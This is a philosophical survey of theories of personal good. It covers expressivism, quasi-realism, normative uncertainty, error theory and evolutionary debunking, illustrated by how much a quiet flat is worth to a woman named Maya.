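Suppose a sleep specialist monitors Maya for a week and discovers what is waking her. The specialist now knows something about her good that she doesn't, but may know nothing about her painting or what she would have to give up to pay the rent. Even someone who knew all of that might do her more harm than good by moving her against her will, because she would lose some autonomy, which Rice thinks is good for people in itself. And even if the move left her better off overall, she might have a moral right to choose where she lives. A list of what is good for her can't settle whether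 she has that right.

The worry has some basis. An official who believes in an objective list can claim to be helping people who would reject that help even after full reflection, while one who believes in informed preferences can't. But under other theories of worth, one person can also know another's good better than she does. The doctor who replaced a patient's 0.90 with 0.65 relied on a theory about her preferences. Even if worth depends only on actual preferences, Maya's brother might know that she would gladly take the courtyard flat at $130, but he would still have no right to sign the lease for her.

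## Expressivism about worth

People could agree on every fact about Maya's sleep, preferences and budget and still disagree about what the quiet is worth to her. Suppose her brother says $150 a month and a friend says $300. An expressivist would say that they disagree about what to do, and that neither has missed a fact. An error theorist would conclude that both are wrong, but an expressivist wouldn't, because on the expressivist's view neither was trying to describe a fact.

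The brother's judgement is a practical stance. Roughly, he favours her having the quiet if it costs less than $150 and her keeping the money if it costs more.

Soria Ruiz and Stojanovic (2019), in *On Linguistic Evidence for Expressivism*, compare the claim that pulling a fire alarm for fun is horrible with the claim that it's illegal. A person who learns that it's illegal may decide not to do it, but only because she also wants to obey the law. A person who sincerely calls it horrible is already against doing it. Similarly, learning that the courtyard flat is 15 decibels quieter gives Maya a reason to move only if she cares about noise, while someone who tells her the quiet is worth $300 to her is already recommending something.

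### Expressing a stance and reporting one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, the early expressivists known as emotivists held that moral sentences express attitudes without asserting that the speaker has them. Expressivism is easy to confuse with the view that people who make value judgements are describing their own attitudes. A football fan who shouts "Come on!" expresses support for the team without saying anything that could be false, whereas a fan who says "I support the home side" reports that support and could be saying something false.

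If the brother and the friend were each reporting their own attitudes when they said $150 and $300, they could both be right and would have nothing to argue about. We would also have to check the brother's figure by studying the brother. Expressivists avoid both results by holding that his statement expresses his attitude but is about Maya and the flat.

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed the best-known accounts of the attitude involved. For Blackburn, to value something is typically to have a fairly stable disposition to live and argue in a certain way, and to resist losing that disposition. If Maya values quiet, she looks for it, objects when friends suggest a flat above a bar, and would be sorry to stop caring about it.

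Gibbard compares value judgements to plans. Someone who makes a value judgement accepts norms for what to do, think and feel in various situations, including some they will never face. This explains how the brother can judge what quiet is worth to Maya although he isn't moving house, because he is working out what to do in her position. Accepting a norm resembles planning in that it guides what people do, and discussing norms helps them coordinate. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody can plan to feel relieved.

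### Practical force and deep disagreement

Blackburn's main argument is that facts alone never settle what to do. However much Maya learns about the flat, she still has to decide how much importance to give what she has learned. A judgement of worth does help settle what to do, so Blackburn concludes that it can't just be a belief about another fact. Railton, who is not an expressivist, made a related observation about personal good. If a sleep specialist sincerely told Maya that moving would be good for her, and was puzzled that she took this as a recommendation, we would doubt that the specialist understood the words.

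People sometimes judge that something would be good for them but feel no pull towards it. Depressed Dave might sincerely say that treatment would be good for him and still stay in bed. Expressivists can reply that a value judgement normally moves people and that depression interferes. But realists can also explain why value judgements normally move people. Most people want what is good for them, so telling them what that is usually has an effect.

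Soria Ruiz and Stojanovic offer some evidence from language. It sounds natural to say that Nassim thinks eating meat is wrong, although she eats twice as much of it as the average person. The sentence sounds odd if "unpopular" replaces "wrong", because "although" needs a contrast and an opinion about popularity doesn't contrast with anyone's diet. This shows that we expect value judgements to affect conduct. The expectation could come from the meaning of "wrong", as expressivists think, or from what we know about people who use the word.

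The other main argument starts from disagreement. If one person uses "football" for the game with a round ball and another for the game with an oval one, they aren't really disagreeing when they argue about whether players may carry the ball. But a hedonist and an ascetic, who thinks the best life involves giving up pleasure, do seem to disagree about what is good for people, even though they use completely different tests to decide what to call "good". Expressivists explain this by saying the two disagree about how to live.

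This is a good argument against anyone who thinks "good for Maya" means "pleasant for Maya", but it is weaker against other realists. Two jewellers can use different tests for gold and still disagree about whether a ring is gold, because both are talking about the same metal. A realist could say that the hedonist and the ascetic are also talking about the same thing, but would then have to explain what makes this true.

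### Brown on what is good for a person

Maya might judge that the courtyard flat would be good for her but that she should leave it to the couple with a newborn. If both judgements are practical stances, expressivists need to explain how they differ, and they can't say, as realists can, that the judgements concern different facts. In *How to Be a Prudential Expressivist*, Brown (2025) argues that earlier expressivists had no explanation of this difference. Brown assumes that judgements of personal good guide action as moral judgements do, an assumption some philosophers don't share.

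Blackburn distinguishes moral attitudes from other kinds of valuing by the further attitudes that come with them, such as disapproving of people who don't share them, but this doesn't pick out judgements about personal good. Gibbard treats moral judgements as accepting norms for when to feel guilt and anger, but has no matching proposal for personal good. Michael Ridge, another expressivist, thinks that a value judgement combines a stance about which standards to reason by with a belief about how those standards rank something. He could say that judgements of personal good use the standards that concern wellbeing, but that would rely on the notion he needs to explain.

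Brown generalises Gibbard's approach to morality, proposing that expressivists find a response for each kind of value judgement and treat the judgement as being about when that response is rational, meaning fitting or warranted. For personal good, Brown takes the response from Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On Darwall's theory, something is good for a person if it is rational to want it for her insofar as one cares for her. The expressivist adds that calling a want rational expresses a stance.

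This separates Maya's two judgements. Her view that the flat would be good for her is about what to want out of care for her, while her view about the couple takes other people into account. The landlord may want her to take the flat because it is standing empty, but wanting this isn't the same as judging that it would be good for her. A surveyor who doesn't care about Maya can still judge what it would be rational for someone who cared about her to want for her. The theory also extends naturally to amounts. If quiet is worth $150 a month to Maya, anyone who cares for her should want her to have the quiet rather than an extra $140 a month, and an extra $160 rather than the quiet.

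Nearly everyone who has written about Darwall's theory objects that it is circular. To care for Maya is, at least partly, to want things to go well for her. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring as involving joy when someone flourishes, frustration at her misfortunes, fear when she is in danger and relief when she escapes. "Flourishing" and "misfortune" refer to how well her life is going. So the theory explains what is good for Maya in terms of what caring people should want for her, and explains caring in terms of what is good for Maya. Darwall could accept this circularity, because an analysis can be informative without reducing one notion to another. But expressivists promise to explain what value judgements are without relying on any, so they can't accept it.

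Brown first replaces "wants things to go well for Maya" with "wants whatever it is rational to want for Maya insofar as one cares for her". The new phrase no longer mentions wellbeing, but it still contains the words "rational" and "cares".

The word "rational" is part of the content of the desire, so Brown needs to explain what it is to want what is rational. Expressivists already say that to *believe* a want is rational is to accept certain norms. Brown explains the desire by how it works together with such beliefs. If the brother accepts norms in favour of wanting sleep for the people he cares about, his desire that Maya do well is the state that, given those norms, leads him to want her to sleep.

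Brown replaces the word "cares" with a list of the attitudes that make up caring, including the joys, fears and hopes that Jaworska describes. The desire that Maya do well is on this list, so the definition still refers to the thing it defines. Brown considers this harmless, because a person can have a desire as part of a web of attitudes that depend on one another.

Philosophers often define mental states by their connections to one another, so Brown's last step is legitimate. It is less clear that the connections Brown describes pick out caring for a person. A patron might follow a painter's career with joy, pride and fear, yet want her to be miserable because misery improves her work. We would naturally say that he cares about her paintings and not about her, since he ignores her own good, but a person's good is the notion Brown is trying to explain. On Brown's view, the ascetic who wants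 a friend to renounce pleasure does care for that friend, so Brown needs a way to tell the ascetic from the patron without mentioning anyone's good.

Brown also offers an admittedly speculative account of why people have the concept of personal good. From their second year, children respond to other people's distress. In late childhood and adolescence they begin to respond to someone's whole situation in life, and can then ask which parts of it deserve a response. Brown thinks we use phrases like "good for her" to ask this question.

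### How expressivists earn the word "correct"

Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer held that value judgements are neither true nor false. If that is right, nobody can give a correct answer about what the quiet is worth to Maya. Blackburn and Gibbard, who are quasi-realists, are more ambitious. They start from attitudes and try to justify saying nearly everything that realists say.

Expressivists usually rely on deflationism, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it, to explain how claims about worth can be true. If the brother is entitled to say that quiet is worth $150 to Maya, he is equally entitled to say that this is true. *Chapter 7 Truth* (2014), a blog post about Ridge's book *Impassioned Belief*, describes this as getting truth "on the cheap". Ridge rejects deflationism. He thinks a sentence can be true or false only if it looks like a statement and there are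 standards for using it properly. Talk about worth seems to meet this condition, since people expect reasons for a valuation and object when it ignores something relevant.

A quasi-realist also has to explain what it means to think you might be wrong. Suppose Maya says, "I think the quiet is worth $150 to me, but I might be mistaken." On Blackburn's reading, which Ridge (2015) sets out in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, she is worried that some improvement in her outlook, such as learning more or imagining the alternatives more vividly, would lead her to give up the judgement. Railton's ideal adviser is similar, except that Railton builds full information into the definition of what is good for her. For Blackburn, whether a change counts as an improvement is itself a value judgement, so if Maya thinks that frightening articles about noise and heart disease distort people's judgement,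 she needn't count reading them as an improvement.

Suppose a surveyor who has never heard the lorries says that quiet is worth $20 a month to Maya. A quasi-realist can say that this valuation is false, that the surveyor was careless, and that the valuation would still be false if everybody, including Maya, agreed with it. Quasi-realists treat this last claim, which sounds realist, as one more value judgement. Similarly, someone who says that sleep would be good for Maya even if nobody thought so is in favour of her sleeping in that situation too.

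The surveyor is easy to correct if the figure is low because the surveyor doesn't know about the lorries. But if the surveyor learns everything and still says $20, a quasi-realist has no further evidence to offer. The quasi-realist can still call the figure wrong, but only by taking a stance on how much Maya's sleep matters.

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan argued that Blackburn's account of error makes people too sure of themselves. Suppose one of Colin's deepest judgements would survive every change he would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, Colin can't make sense of the thought that this judgement might be mistaken. Yet he can think that other people's equally stable judgements are mistaken, because he disagrees with them. Blackburn replied in 2009, and the debate has continued. Egan's objection matters less for Maya's flat than for the value of suffering, since few opinions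 about the price of quiet would survive every improvement.

If quasi-realists can say everything that realists say, it becomes hard to tell the two views apart. Lillehammer and Möller, in *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism*, discuss the resulting dilemma, on which quasi-realism either collapses into realism or fails to achieve what it set out to do. Realists who identify value with ordinary facts often face the objection that their view allows two conflicting value judgements to both be true. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that they can answer this objection by copying the quasi-realists, and suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant.

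Realism and quasi-realism do differ in a way that bears on Maya's question. A realist can say that the brother is right because his judgement matches a fact. A quasi-realist explains the judgement by the brother's attitudes, and then agrees or disagrees with it. So when a quasi-realist says there is a correct answer about what quiet is worth, that is true in the ordinary sense, but it gives us nothing independent of our values to check the answer against.

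### If it is worth $150, take the flat

Consider a simple argument about a flat that costs $130 more.

1. The quiet is worth $150 a month to Maya.
2. If the quiet is worth $150 a month to Maya, she should take the flat.
3. So she should take the flat.

The argument is obviously valid. But a person who says the first sentence takes a stance on the quiet, while a person who says the second doesn't, since even someone who thinks the quiet is worthless could accept it. If the meaning of "the quiet is worth $150" is the stance it expresses, then the words seem to mean different things in the two sentences, and the argument should fail, as it would if it relied on two meanings of "bank". Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

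Gibbard's reply, in its later form, is to explain meaning by what a judgement rules out. He imagines someone with a complete view of the facts and a complete plan for every situation. "Lorries pass at night" rules out some views of the facts, and "Maya should take the flat" rules out some plans. An "if" sentence rules out combinations, and a person can accept it before making up her mind about either part. For Maya's argument there are four possibilities:

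| Is the quiet worth $150 to her? | Should she take the flat? | Which premise rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | neither |
| yes | no | the second |
| no | yes | the first |
| no | no | the first |

Together, the premises rule out every row but the first, so anyone who accepts both has to accept the conclusion. The words also make the same contribution to both premises, because they divide the rows the same way in each.

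This reproduces the logic, but expressivists also have to explain why the attitudes conflict. Suppose Maya thinks that she should take the flat, while her friend concludes that it isn't true that she should, because either choice would be fine. For expressivists, Maya's view is a plan to take it. Her friend seems to *tolerate* staying, which differs from planning to stay and also from merely lacking a plan, as someone who had never heard of the flat would. But it isn't obvious why planning to take the flat should be inconsistent with tolerating staying, in the way that believing something is inconsistent with denying it.

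The philosopher Mark Schroeder answers by supposing that all value judgements involve one basic attitude, which he calls *being for*. When Maya thinks that she should take the flat, she is *for blaming* herself if she stays, while the friend is *for not blaming* her. They have the same attitude towards contradictory things, which explains why they can't both be right. But to cover sentences that mix facts and values, Schroeder has to treat ordinary beliefs in the same way. Believing that lorries pass at night would mean being for proceeding as if they do. He acknowledges that this has many drawbacks.

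Schwarz reports in *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* that Bob Beddor has instead suggested keeping an ordinary descriptive account of what "ought" sentences mean, even if there are no objective facts about what people ought to do. That would remove the original problem, but it would also give up the idea that value words have a special kind of meaning.

### How much, and how sure

Suppose Maya's sister and Maya's friend know everything about how she sleeps, paints and spends her money, and are unsure only how much unbroken sleep matters compared with the other things. The sister is 90 per cent sure that quiet is worth $100 a month to Maya, and 10 per cent sure that it is worth nothing. The friend is 30 per cent sure that it is worth $300 a month, and 70 per cent sure that it is worth nothing. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives $90 a month in both cases.

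The friend and the sister would both advise Maya to take the flat for an extra $80 and refuse it at $120, but their opinions differ. If the flat costs $200 more, the friend has good reason to think harder, because becoming convinced of the $300 figure would change the friend's advice. The sister has no such reason, because she is certain of the $100 figure, which is less than $200.

Michael Smith used differences of this kind to argue against expressivism in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). Value judgements vary in importance, which is how much the person judging thinks the thing matters, in certitude, which is how sure that person is, and in robustness, which is how well the judgement holds up under new information and reflection. Someone whose opinions follow whichever newspaper she last read can be very sure of a view that isn't robust at all.

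A realist can easily account for all of this. The friend believes that the amount is $300, holds that belief to degree 0.3, and may or may not keep it. A desire may or may not last too, but its only other feature seems to be its strength. If that strength represents how much quiet matters, nothing is left to represent how sure the friend is. Plans don't help either, since it is doubtful that they come in degrees at all.

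Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, replied by adding a belief. He proposed that judging that quiet is worth $300 to Maya means favouring doing what a certain kind of adviser would recommend, and believing that such an adviser would put the figure at $300. Certitude is the strength of the belief, and importance is how much the adviser would favour the quiet. People can have different advisers in mind, so the theory doesn't turn into Railton's. But the friend could be certain what the adviser would say and still wonder whether the adviser would be right. Ridge answered that this problem arises only in a narrow range of cases, and that it isn't clear that ordinary people have degrees of confidence about them.

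He later tried to cover those cases too, by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, compared with her other desires. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, point out that falling in love would then make someone less sure of her moral views, by strengthening her other desires. If only the absolute strength of the desire counted, a bout of depression could remove her certainty by weakening that desire. Also, nobody can be more than 100 per cent sure of a belief, but desire has no obvious maximum strength.

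Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any expressivist theory with a real chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also solve Smith's. Schroeder's extra layer allows how strongly someone is for blaming to vary separately from how severe the blame is. Someone who is strongly for blaming tax evaders mildly is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for blaming them severely suspects that it is a major one. Similarly, the sister would be strongly for mildly wanting quiet for Maya, and the friend would be weakly for strongly wanting it.

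Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson have been the most persistent critics of these replies, and their 2012 paper *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* criticizes Sepielli's. MacAskill and colleagues repeat the objection about depression and add that a demon could give you an excellent reason to be for blaming something you don't think is wrong. They also object to how Sepielli sets the maximum. We are all completely certain that tax evasion either is or isn't wrong, so on his account we would have to be completely for "blaming or not blaming" it. Anyone less than certain that it is wrong would then have to prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy.

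Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, thinks that simple desires already have enough structure. Psychologists once measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, but in 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the two sides separately. This distinguishes a person who strongly wants something and also strongly wants to avoid it from one who doesn't care. Makins suggests that moral doubt consists in this conflict. The conflict often accompanies doubt, but Maya could be sure that the quiet is worth exactly as much as the evenings out she would give up for it, and still feel torn. Another proposal likens some doubts about value to hesitation over borderline cases of a vague word. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, argue that this proposal has the same problem as the earlier ones.

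Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up looking for another feature of desire. A common view of ordinary belief is that a person's credence, or degree of belief, consists roughly in how much she would be willing to bet. Ridge thinks that expressivists can say the same about value. He considers a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't. If someone finds the two equally attractive and values every dollar equally, her credence *p* that lying is wrong satisfies

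1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 500,

which gives *p* = 4/9, or about 0.44.

No bookmaker could settle such a bet, and Ridge admits that it is unclear what it would be to want one. He therefore defines betting broadly, as risking something one cares about on the truth of a claim. A believer in karma who tells a lie is betting that lying isn't wrong. Someone without such beliefs may still want to do whatever is best, and risks failing to do so in every hard choice. When Maya pays $200 extra for the flat, she risks failing to do what is best for her if the quiet is worth less than that. We can tell how sure she is from how much she would risk in this way.

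Ridge tests the account on Jones, who thinks a certain pleasure and a certain achievement would be equally good if they are good at all. Jones is 90 per cent sure the pleasure is good and 70 per cent sure the achievement is. We would expect him to choose the pleasure, although he should want each equally. Ridge explains the choice by Jones's general desire to do what is best, which he is more likely to satisfy by choosing the pleasure.

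The betting account has known problems. Offering Ridge a large sum to bang his head against a wall would make him more confident that he was about to do it, so a bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure. How much a person will bet on one claim also depends on her credences in many others. Ridge replies that realists who explain credence in this way have the same problems.

Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson answered that his account also faces severe difficulties that don't arise if value judgements are ordinary beliefs. One seems to be that expressivists still have to explain what the friend's state of mind is. The friend is only 30 per cent confident that quiet is worth $300 to Maya, and so hasn't taken the stance that expressivists identify with that judgement. We can describe how the friend would bet, but not the attitude behind the bets. For a realist, the friend has the same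 kind of belief as a more confident person, only weaker.

Ridge says that existing quasi-realist theories are about all-out judgements, the kind that settle what to do. He thinks quasi-realists can accept both all-out beliefs and credences, as long as neither reduces to the other. But many philosophers think that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it, and Ridge concedes that quasi-realism may be in trouble if they are right. An expressivist could deny that anyone is ever 30 per cent sure about what matters. Few expressivists do, because people often say they are fairly sure, or not at all sure, that something is worth the money.

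## Whether doubts about moral facts extend to what is good for a person

Many people doubt that there are moral facts but take it for granted that a hip replacement can be good for a patient. They may say that whether the health service ought to pay for the operation depends on your values, but they would find it obvious that the patient would be better off walking without pain. Some philosophers combine the two attitudes deliberately. Richard Joyce, an error theorist about morality, writes that people who stop believing in moral reasons will still have plenty of self-interested reasons to be nice to others.

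The combination holds up only if the grounds for doubting moral facts don't apply equally to facts about what is good for a person.

### Five features of moral judgements

Philosophers call a judgement normative if it bears directly on what to do, think or feel. "You ought to apologise" is normative, but "The fridge is empty" isn't, even though an empty fridge may give you a reason to go shopping. Most philosophers agree that moral judgements are normative, whatever else they dispute about them. In *Dear Prudence*, Fletcher (2021) lists five features that lead them to this view. To make his parity argument, he checks whether judgements about what is good for a person share those features.

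Moral judgements use words such as "ought", "must", "good" and "bad". So do judgements of personal good, as when a doctor says that you'd be better off having the surgery. Sharing these words does little by itself to show that the two kinds of judgement are alike, since we also talk about good toasters and say that oil is good for engines.

Moral judgements have authority over what to do. If Maya concludes that it would be wrong to take the courtyard flat, she will usually consider the question settled. Her own good has less authority when other people's interests are at stake, but Fletcher thinks this is only because morality often outweighs it. When a choice affects nobody else, learning that an option would be bad enough for you is normally enough to settle that you shouldn't take it. We also often excuse people from a moral demand because meeting it would be too bad for them.

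Moral judgements are closely connected to feelings and motivation. We expect people who think an action is wrong to feel guilty if they do it, and we think something has gone wrong with them if they don't care at all. Similarly, we expect a patient who thinks surgery would be best for him to prefer having it. Fletcher suggests that the connection may be even closer for judgements about what is good for a person than for moral judgements.

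People can disagree deeply about what is good for a person, just as they can about morality, without misunderstanding each other. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked. Even with all the facts about the machine, some philosophers think a life in it would lack nothing if it was pleasant enough, while others think it would contain almost nothing good.

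Finally, it seems odd to let someone else make all your moral judgements. It would also be odd for an athlete to let a doctor decide whether health matters more than winning, although she can reasonably rely on the doctor to tell her what would make her healthier.

Fletcher doesn't think any one of these features is enough to make a judgement normative. He argues that judgements of personal good have all of them, while judgements about law, etiquette or a company's dress code have only some. This is good evidence that "the operation would be good for him" is more like "you ought to apologise" than like "the fridge is empty".

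Brown, in *A Plea for Prudence*, finds the argument persuasive but thinks it leaves open what distinguishes judgements of personal good from other normative judgements. Brown also questions whether self-interest has its own kind of "ought". We can ask what someone ought to do about travelling on the Trans-Siberian Railway, but nobody thinks there is a special Trans-Siberian "ought". If self-interest is like that, the patient's reasons for having surgery are of the same basic kind as moral reasons. It would then be harder to accept the patient's reasons while rejecting moral ones on the ground that reasons are strange.

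### Benefit as an ordinary fact

Other philosophers think that benefit and harm are descriptive matters. Streumer compares them to beauty. A painting's beauty may give people a reason to see it, and may be why burning it would be wrong, but Streumer doesn't think this makes beauty itself normative. Jonas Olson's main objection is that we already have plenty of normative concepts and shouldn't add welfare to them if we can manage without doing so. Olson also doubts that deep disagreement about welfare does much to show that it is normative, because people disagree just as deeply about genres. Two critics who know everything about a film can still disagree about whether it is a western.

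If benefit is descriptive, doubts about moral facts needn't affect it. "The operation would benefit him" would be the same kind of claim as "the joint would last fifteen years". To show that benefit is descriptive, one has to claim that being good for someone just *is* fulfilling that person's desires, or giving that person pleasure. The weaker claim that what is good for people depends on what they want isn't enough. As Fletcher points out, a utilitarian thinks that descriptive facts about pleasure make actions right or wrong, yet we don't conclude that "wrong" is a descriptive word. Anyone who makes the identity claim also has to explain why people who accept different theories of personal good seem to disagree rather than to be using the words differently. Fletcher doesn't claim that this is impossible.

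In *Normativity, prudence and welfare*, Ridge (2024) accepts half of Fletcher's conclusion. He thinks that "prudentially, I ought to eat less fatty food" is normative, but "eating less fatty food would be good for me" isn't. On his test, a claim isn't normative if someone who believes there are no reasons to do anything could accept it. Such a person could say, "Investing in this fund would be best for me, but why does that matter?" It would make no sense for them to say, "Investing is what I prudentially ought to do, but there is no reason to do it."

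Ridge's other argument concerns a patient who has six months to live, in a life that will be only just worth living. A surgeon offers to put each half of her brain into a healthy young body, and each half can carry her memories and character. The two people who wake up can't both be her, since they are two different people, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. So she won't survive the operation, and only refusing it would add to her own welfare. But Derek Parfit argued that what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to you in the right way, not that you survive in this strict sense. A patient who agrees with Parfit could choose the operation while admitting that refusing it would be better for her own welfare. If she isn't confused, then judging that something is best for you doesn't commit you to thinking that you ought to do it.

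Ridge proposes that welfare is only conditionally normative, meaning that if there are any prudential reasons, the fact that an action would increase your welfare is one of them. This explains why people who reject all such reasons can still argue about welfare, just as an atheist can argue about what the New Testament requires. On this view, someone who doubts that there are any reasons can also believe that a hip replacement is good for the patient, but not that the patient ought to have it.

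The test of what makes sense to say supports Ridge's argument less strongly than he needs. People also say, "I know it's morally wrong, but why does that matter?" Ridge thinks that if stealing is wrong, it follows that there is a reason not to steal, so he has to say these speakers are confused or using "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong". Fletcher could say the same about the speaker who sees no reason to make the best investment.

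### What error theorists deny

According to Mackie's error theory, moral judgements presuppose objectively prescriptive facts, which are facts about what people should do regardless of what they want, and no such facts exist. In *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, Jaquet (2023) distinguishes two versions of the theory that philosophers often conflate.

One doubt about moral facts concerns categorical reasons, which a person has whatever she wants. A smoker who wants to avoid cancer has a reason to quit, but it isn't categorical because it depends on that desire. If it's wrong to set a cat on fire, even someone who would enjoy it and has no desire that counts against it seems to have a reason not to do it. Mackie and Joyce deny that there are categorical reasons, apart from those that come from conventions such as table manners. Joyce thinks a person's reasons depend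 on what an adviser much like Railton's would tell her to do, and that this advice would always depend on her desires.

Olson and Streumer defend the other version, which is an objection to irreducibly normative facts. These are facts about reasons, value or duty that aren't identical to any natural fact, such as a fact about pleasure or desire. The objection applies even to reasons a person has only because of what she wants.

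For "the quiet is worth $150 a month to Maya", the consequences depend on the version and on what the sentence means.

| Meaning of the sentence | If there are no categorical reasons | If there are no irreducibly normative facts |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay at most $150 | can be true | can be true |
| She would pay at most $150 if she were fully informed | can be true | can be true |
| The quiet would do her as much good as anything else she could buy for $150 | can be true, unless this would give her a reason whatever she wanted | can be true if benefit is descriptive, otherwise false |
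| She has reason to pay up to $150 | can be true if the reason depends on her desires | false |

If the sentence is false for this kind of reason, it would also be false with $20 or $300 in it. So an error theorist can't say that Maya's brother is closer to the truth than a careless surveyor, except about what she would pay.

Even the milder version may apply to more claims about what is good for a person than its defenders want. Mackie noticed that advice about someone's future welfare can also be categorical if it rests on desires she doesn't yet have and doesn't now care about satisfying. Suppose Maya doesn't care how she will feel at 60, and learning more wouldn't change this. On Joyce's view, she has no reason to protect her health for that age unless doing so serves something else she wants.

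### Whether pain could fail to be bad for anyone

Fletcher (2018), in *Pain for the moral error theory?*, turns the parity between morality and personal good against error theorists.

1. If the arguments for error theory about morality succeed, similar arguments establish error theory about personal good.
2. Error theory about personal good is false, because some things are good or bad for people.
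3. So the arguments for error theory about morality don't succeed.

Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. An earlier version used claims about which beliefs are justified. Error theorists could reply that a justified belief is roughly one that is likely to be true, and that truth is not strange. Fletcher thinks personal good is a better companion because no similar reduction of it looks plausible. He imagines one society that admires, envies and seeks only contemplation, and another that does the same with pleasure. The two societies seem to disagree about what is good for people, yet they are not both talking about the same natural property.

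The second premise is hard to reject. An error theorist about personal good has to say that a stranger's agony isn't bad for the stranger, and that no life goes better or worse than any other for the person living it. This goes further than saying that nobody is obliged to help the stranger.

Jaquet replies that error theorists who object only to categorical reasons can accept that agony is bad for people, because the stranger's desire for it to stop gives him a reason to seek relief. Jaquet grants that Fletcher's argument works against those who object to everything irreducibly normative, but says that most of them are willing to extend their theory to prudential judgements. Streumer argues that all such judgements are false, and Olson is open to the idea. Streumer can presumably still say that agony harms people, since he takes harm to be descriptive, but not that this gives anyone a reason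 to avoid it.

Ridge thinks Fletcher's argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "error theory about personal good". If the phrase covers claims like "agony is bad for him", the second premise is very plausible, but the first fails because those claims aren't normative. If it covers only claims about what people have prudential reason to do, the first premise may be true, but the second is no longer obvious. Thomas Nagel once argued that all reasons are impersonal, so nobody has a special reason to promote her own good, which is much less startling than the claim that agony is harmless.

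Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons that depend on desires are any less strange than moral ones. Matthew Bedke argues that they aren't, since in both cases some fact counts in favour of an action. He compares philosophers who accept only desire-based reasons to people who believe only in witches who cast spells on themselves. If spells are the problem, it doesn't matter whom they affect. Jaquet answers that a combination can be strange when its parts aren't. Causation isn't strange, and neither are past and future events, but a future event causing a past one would be. Similarly, a fact might count in favour of an action only when it is suitably related to what the person wants.

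Jaquet's answer shows that the position is consistent but gives little reason to accept it. Brendan Cline complains that defenders of desire-based reasons never explain how a desire gives anyone a reason. Jaquet says they can treat this as a basic fact that needs no explanation. A realist could reasonably say the same about the fact that agony gives people a reason to avoid it. Joyce offers the further thought that it makes no sense to ask, "A fully rational version of me would advise this, but so what?" But it also seems odd to ask, "This will be agony for me, but so what?"

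### Street's evolutionary argument

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a different reason to doubt realism and applies it to all value, not just morality. Street counts both desires and the unreflective sense that something calls for a response as attitudes, so a realist must hold that truths about value are independent of both.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who were drawn to danger or attacked their own children left few descendants. The influence was mostly indirect, through basic tendencies that we share with other apes and that shape our considered judgements.
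2. A realist has to say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value or that it was related to them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, our judgements are probably mostly wrong. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection can't put us back on course, because we can test value judgements only against other value judgements, which have been blown about in the same way.
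4. If there was a relation, the realist's natural explanation is that seeing the truth about value helped our ancestors to survive.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation. Valuing their own lives and their children's made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them to reproduce, whether or not the judgements were true. A reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove is useful for the same sort of reason.
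6. So realists are left with either widespread error or bad science. If value depends on our attitudes, there is no coincidence to explain.

Judgements about what is good for a person are an obvious target for these doubts. Street's list of judgements that natural selection would favour begins with the judgement that we have reason to do what promotes our survival. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like social insects, we might regard our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community. We might then think that quiet was worth having for Maya only if sleep made her a better worker.

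The argument is a problem for people who think that friendship, knowledge or health is good for Maya whatever her attitudes are. It doesn't threaten the claim that quiet is worth $146 to her because that is the most she would pay, or that it is worth $300 because that is what she would pay if informed. Evolution may have given her the desires, but on these views her desires determine what is good for her, so there is no separate fact that they could fail to match.

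Realists reply that we know some values more directly than this. When Maya burns her hand, she feels how bad the pain is for her, rather than inferring that it is bad from an inherited intuition. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but once they do, she needs no special ability to detect independent truths to know that hurting is bad for her.

Street answers that pain involves an unreflective urge to be rid of it. If that urge is part of what makes pain bad, then pain's badness depends on an attitude, and realism about it is false. If pain is only a sensation, which someone could have without minding, then it is no longer obvious that pain is bad, and we must again explain why evolution would have led us to the truth about whether it is. Some realists respond that they never meant to exclude felt dislike from what makes pain bad. They hold that pain is bad for the sufferer whatever anyone,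 including the sufferer, *believes* about it. This view is sensible, and much of the remaining disagreement is over whether to call it realism.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer the dilemma by considering two possibilities. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then we'll often be right when we judge the things evolution made us enjoy to be good, even though natural selection favoured enjoying many of them because they kept our ancestors alive, not because the judgements were true. If pleasure isn't usually good or pain isn't usually bad, our judgements probably are badly mistaken, and realists should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma raises no new problem for realists in either case. The argument shows that judgements with an evolutionary origin can be right, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that pleasure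 is good.

The appeal to pain covers only part of what people want to know about what is good for them. Maya may know directly how unpleasant it is to be woken by a lorry, but she can't know in the same way how much that matters compared with her friendship with a neighbour. An inherited bias could mislead her when she makes that comparison.

### What philosophers believe

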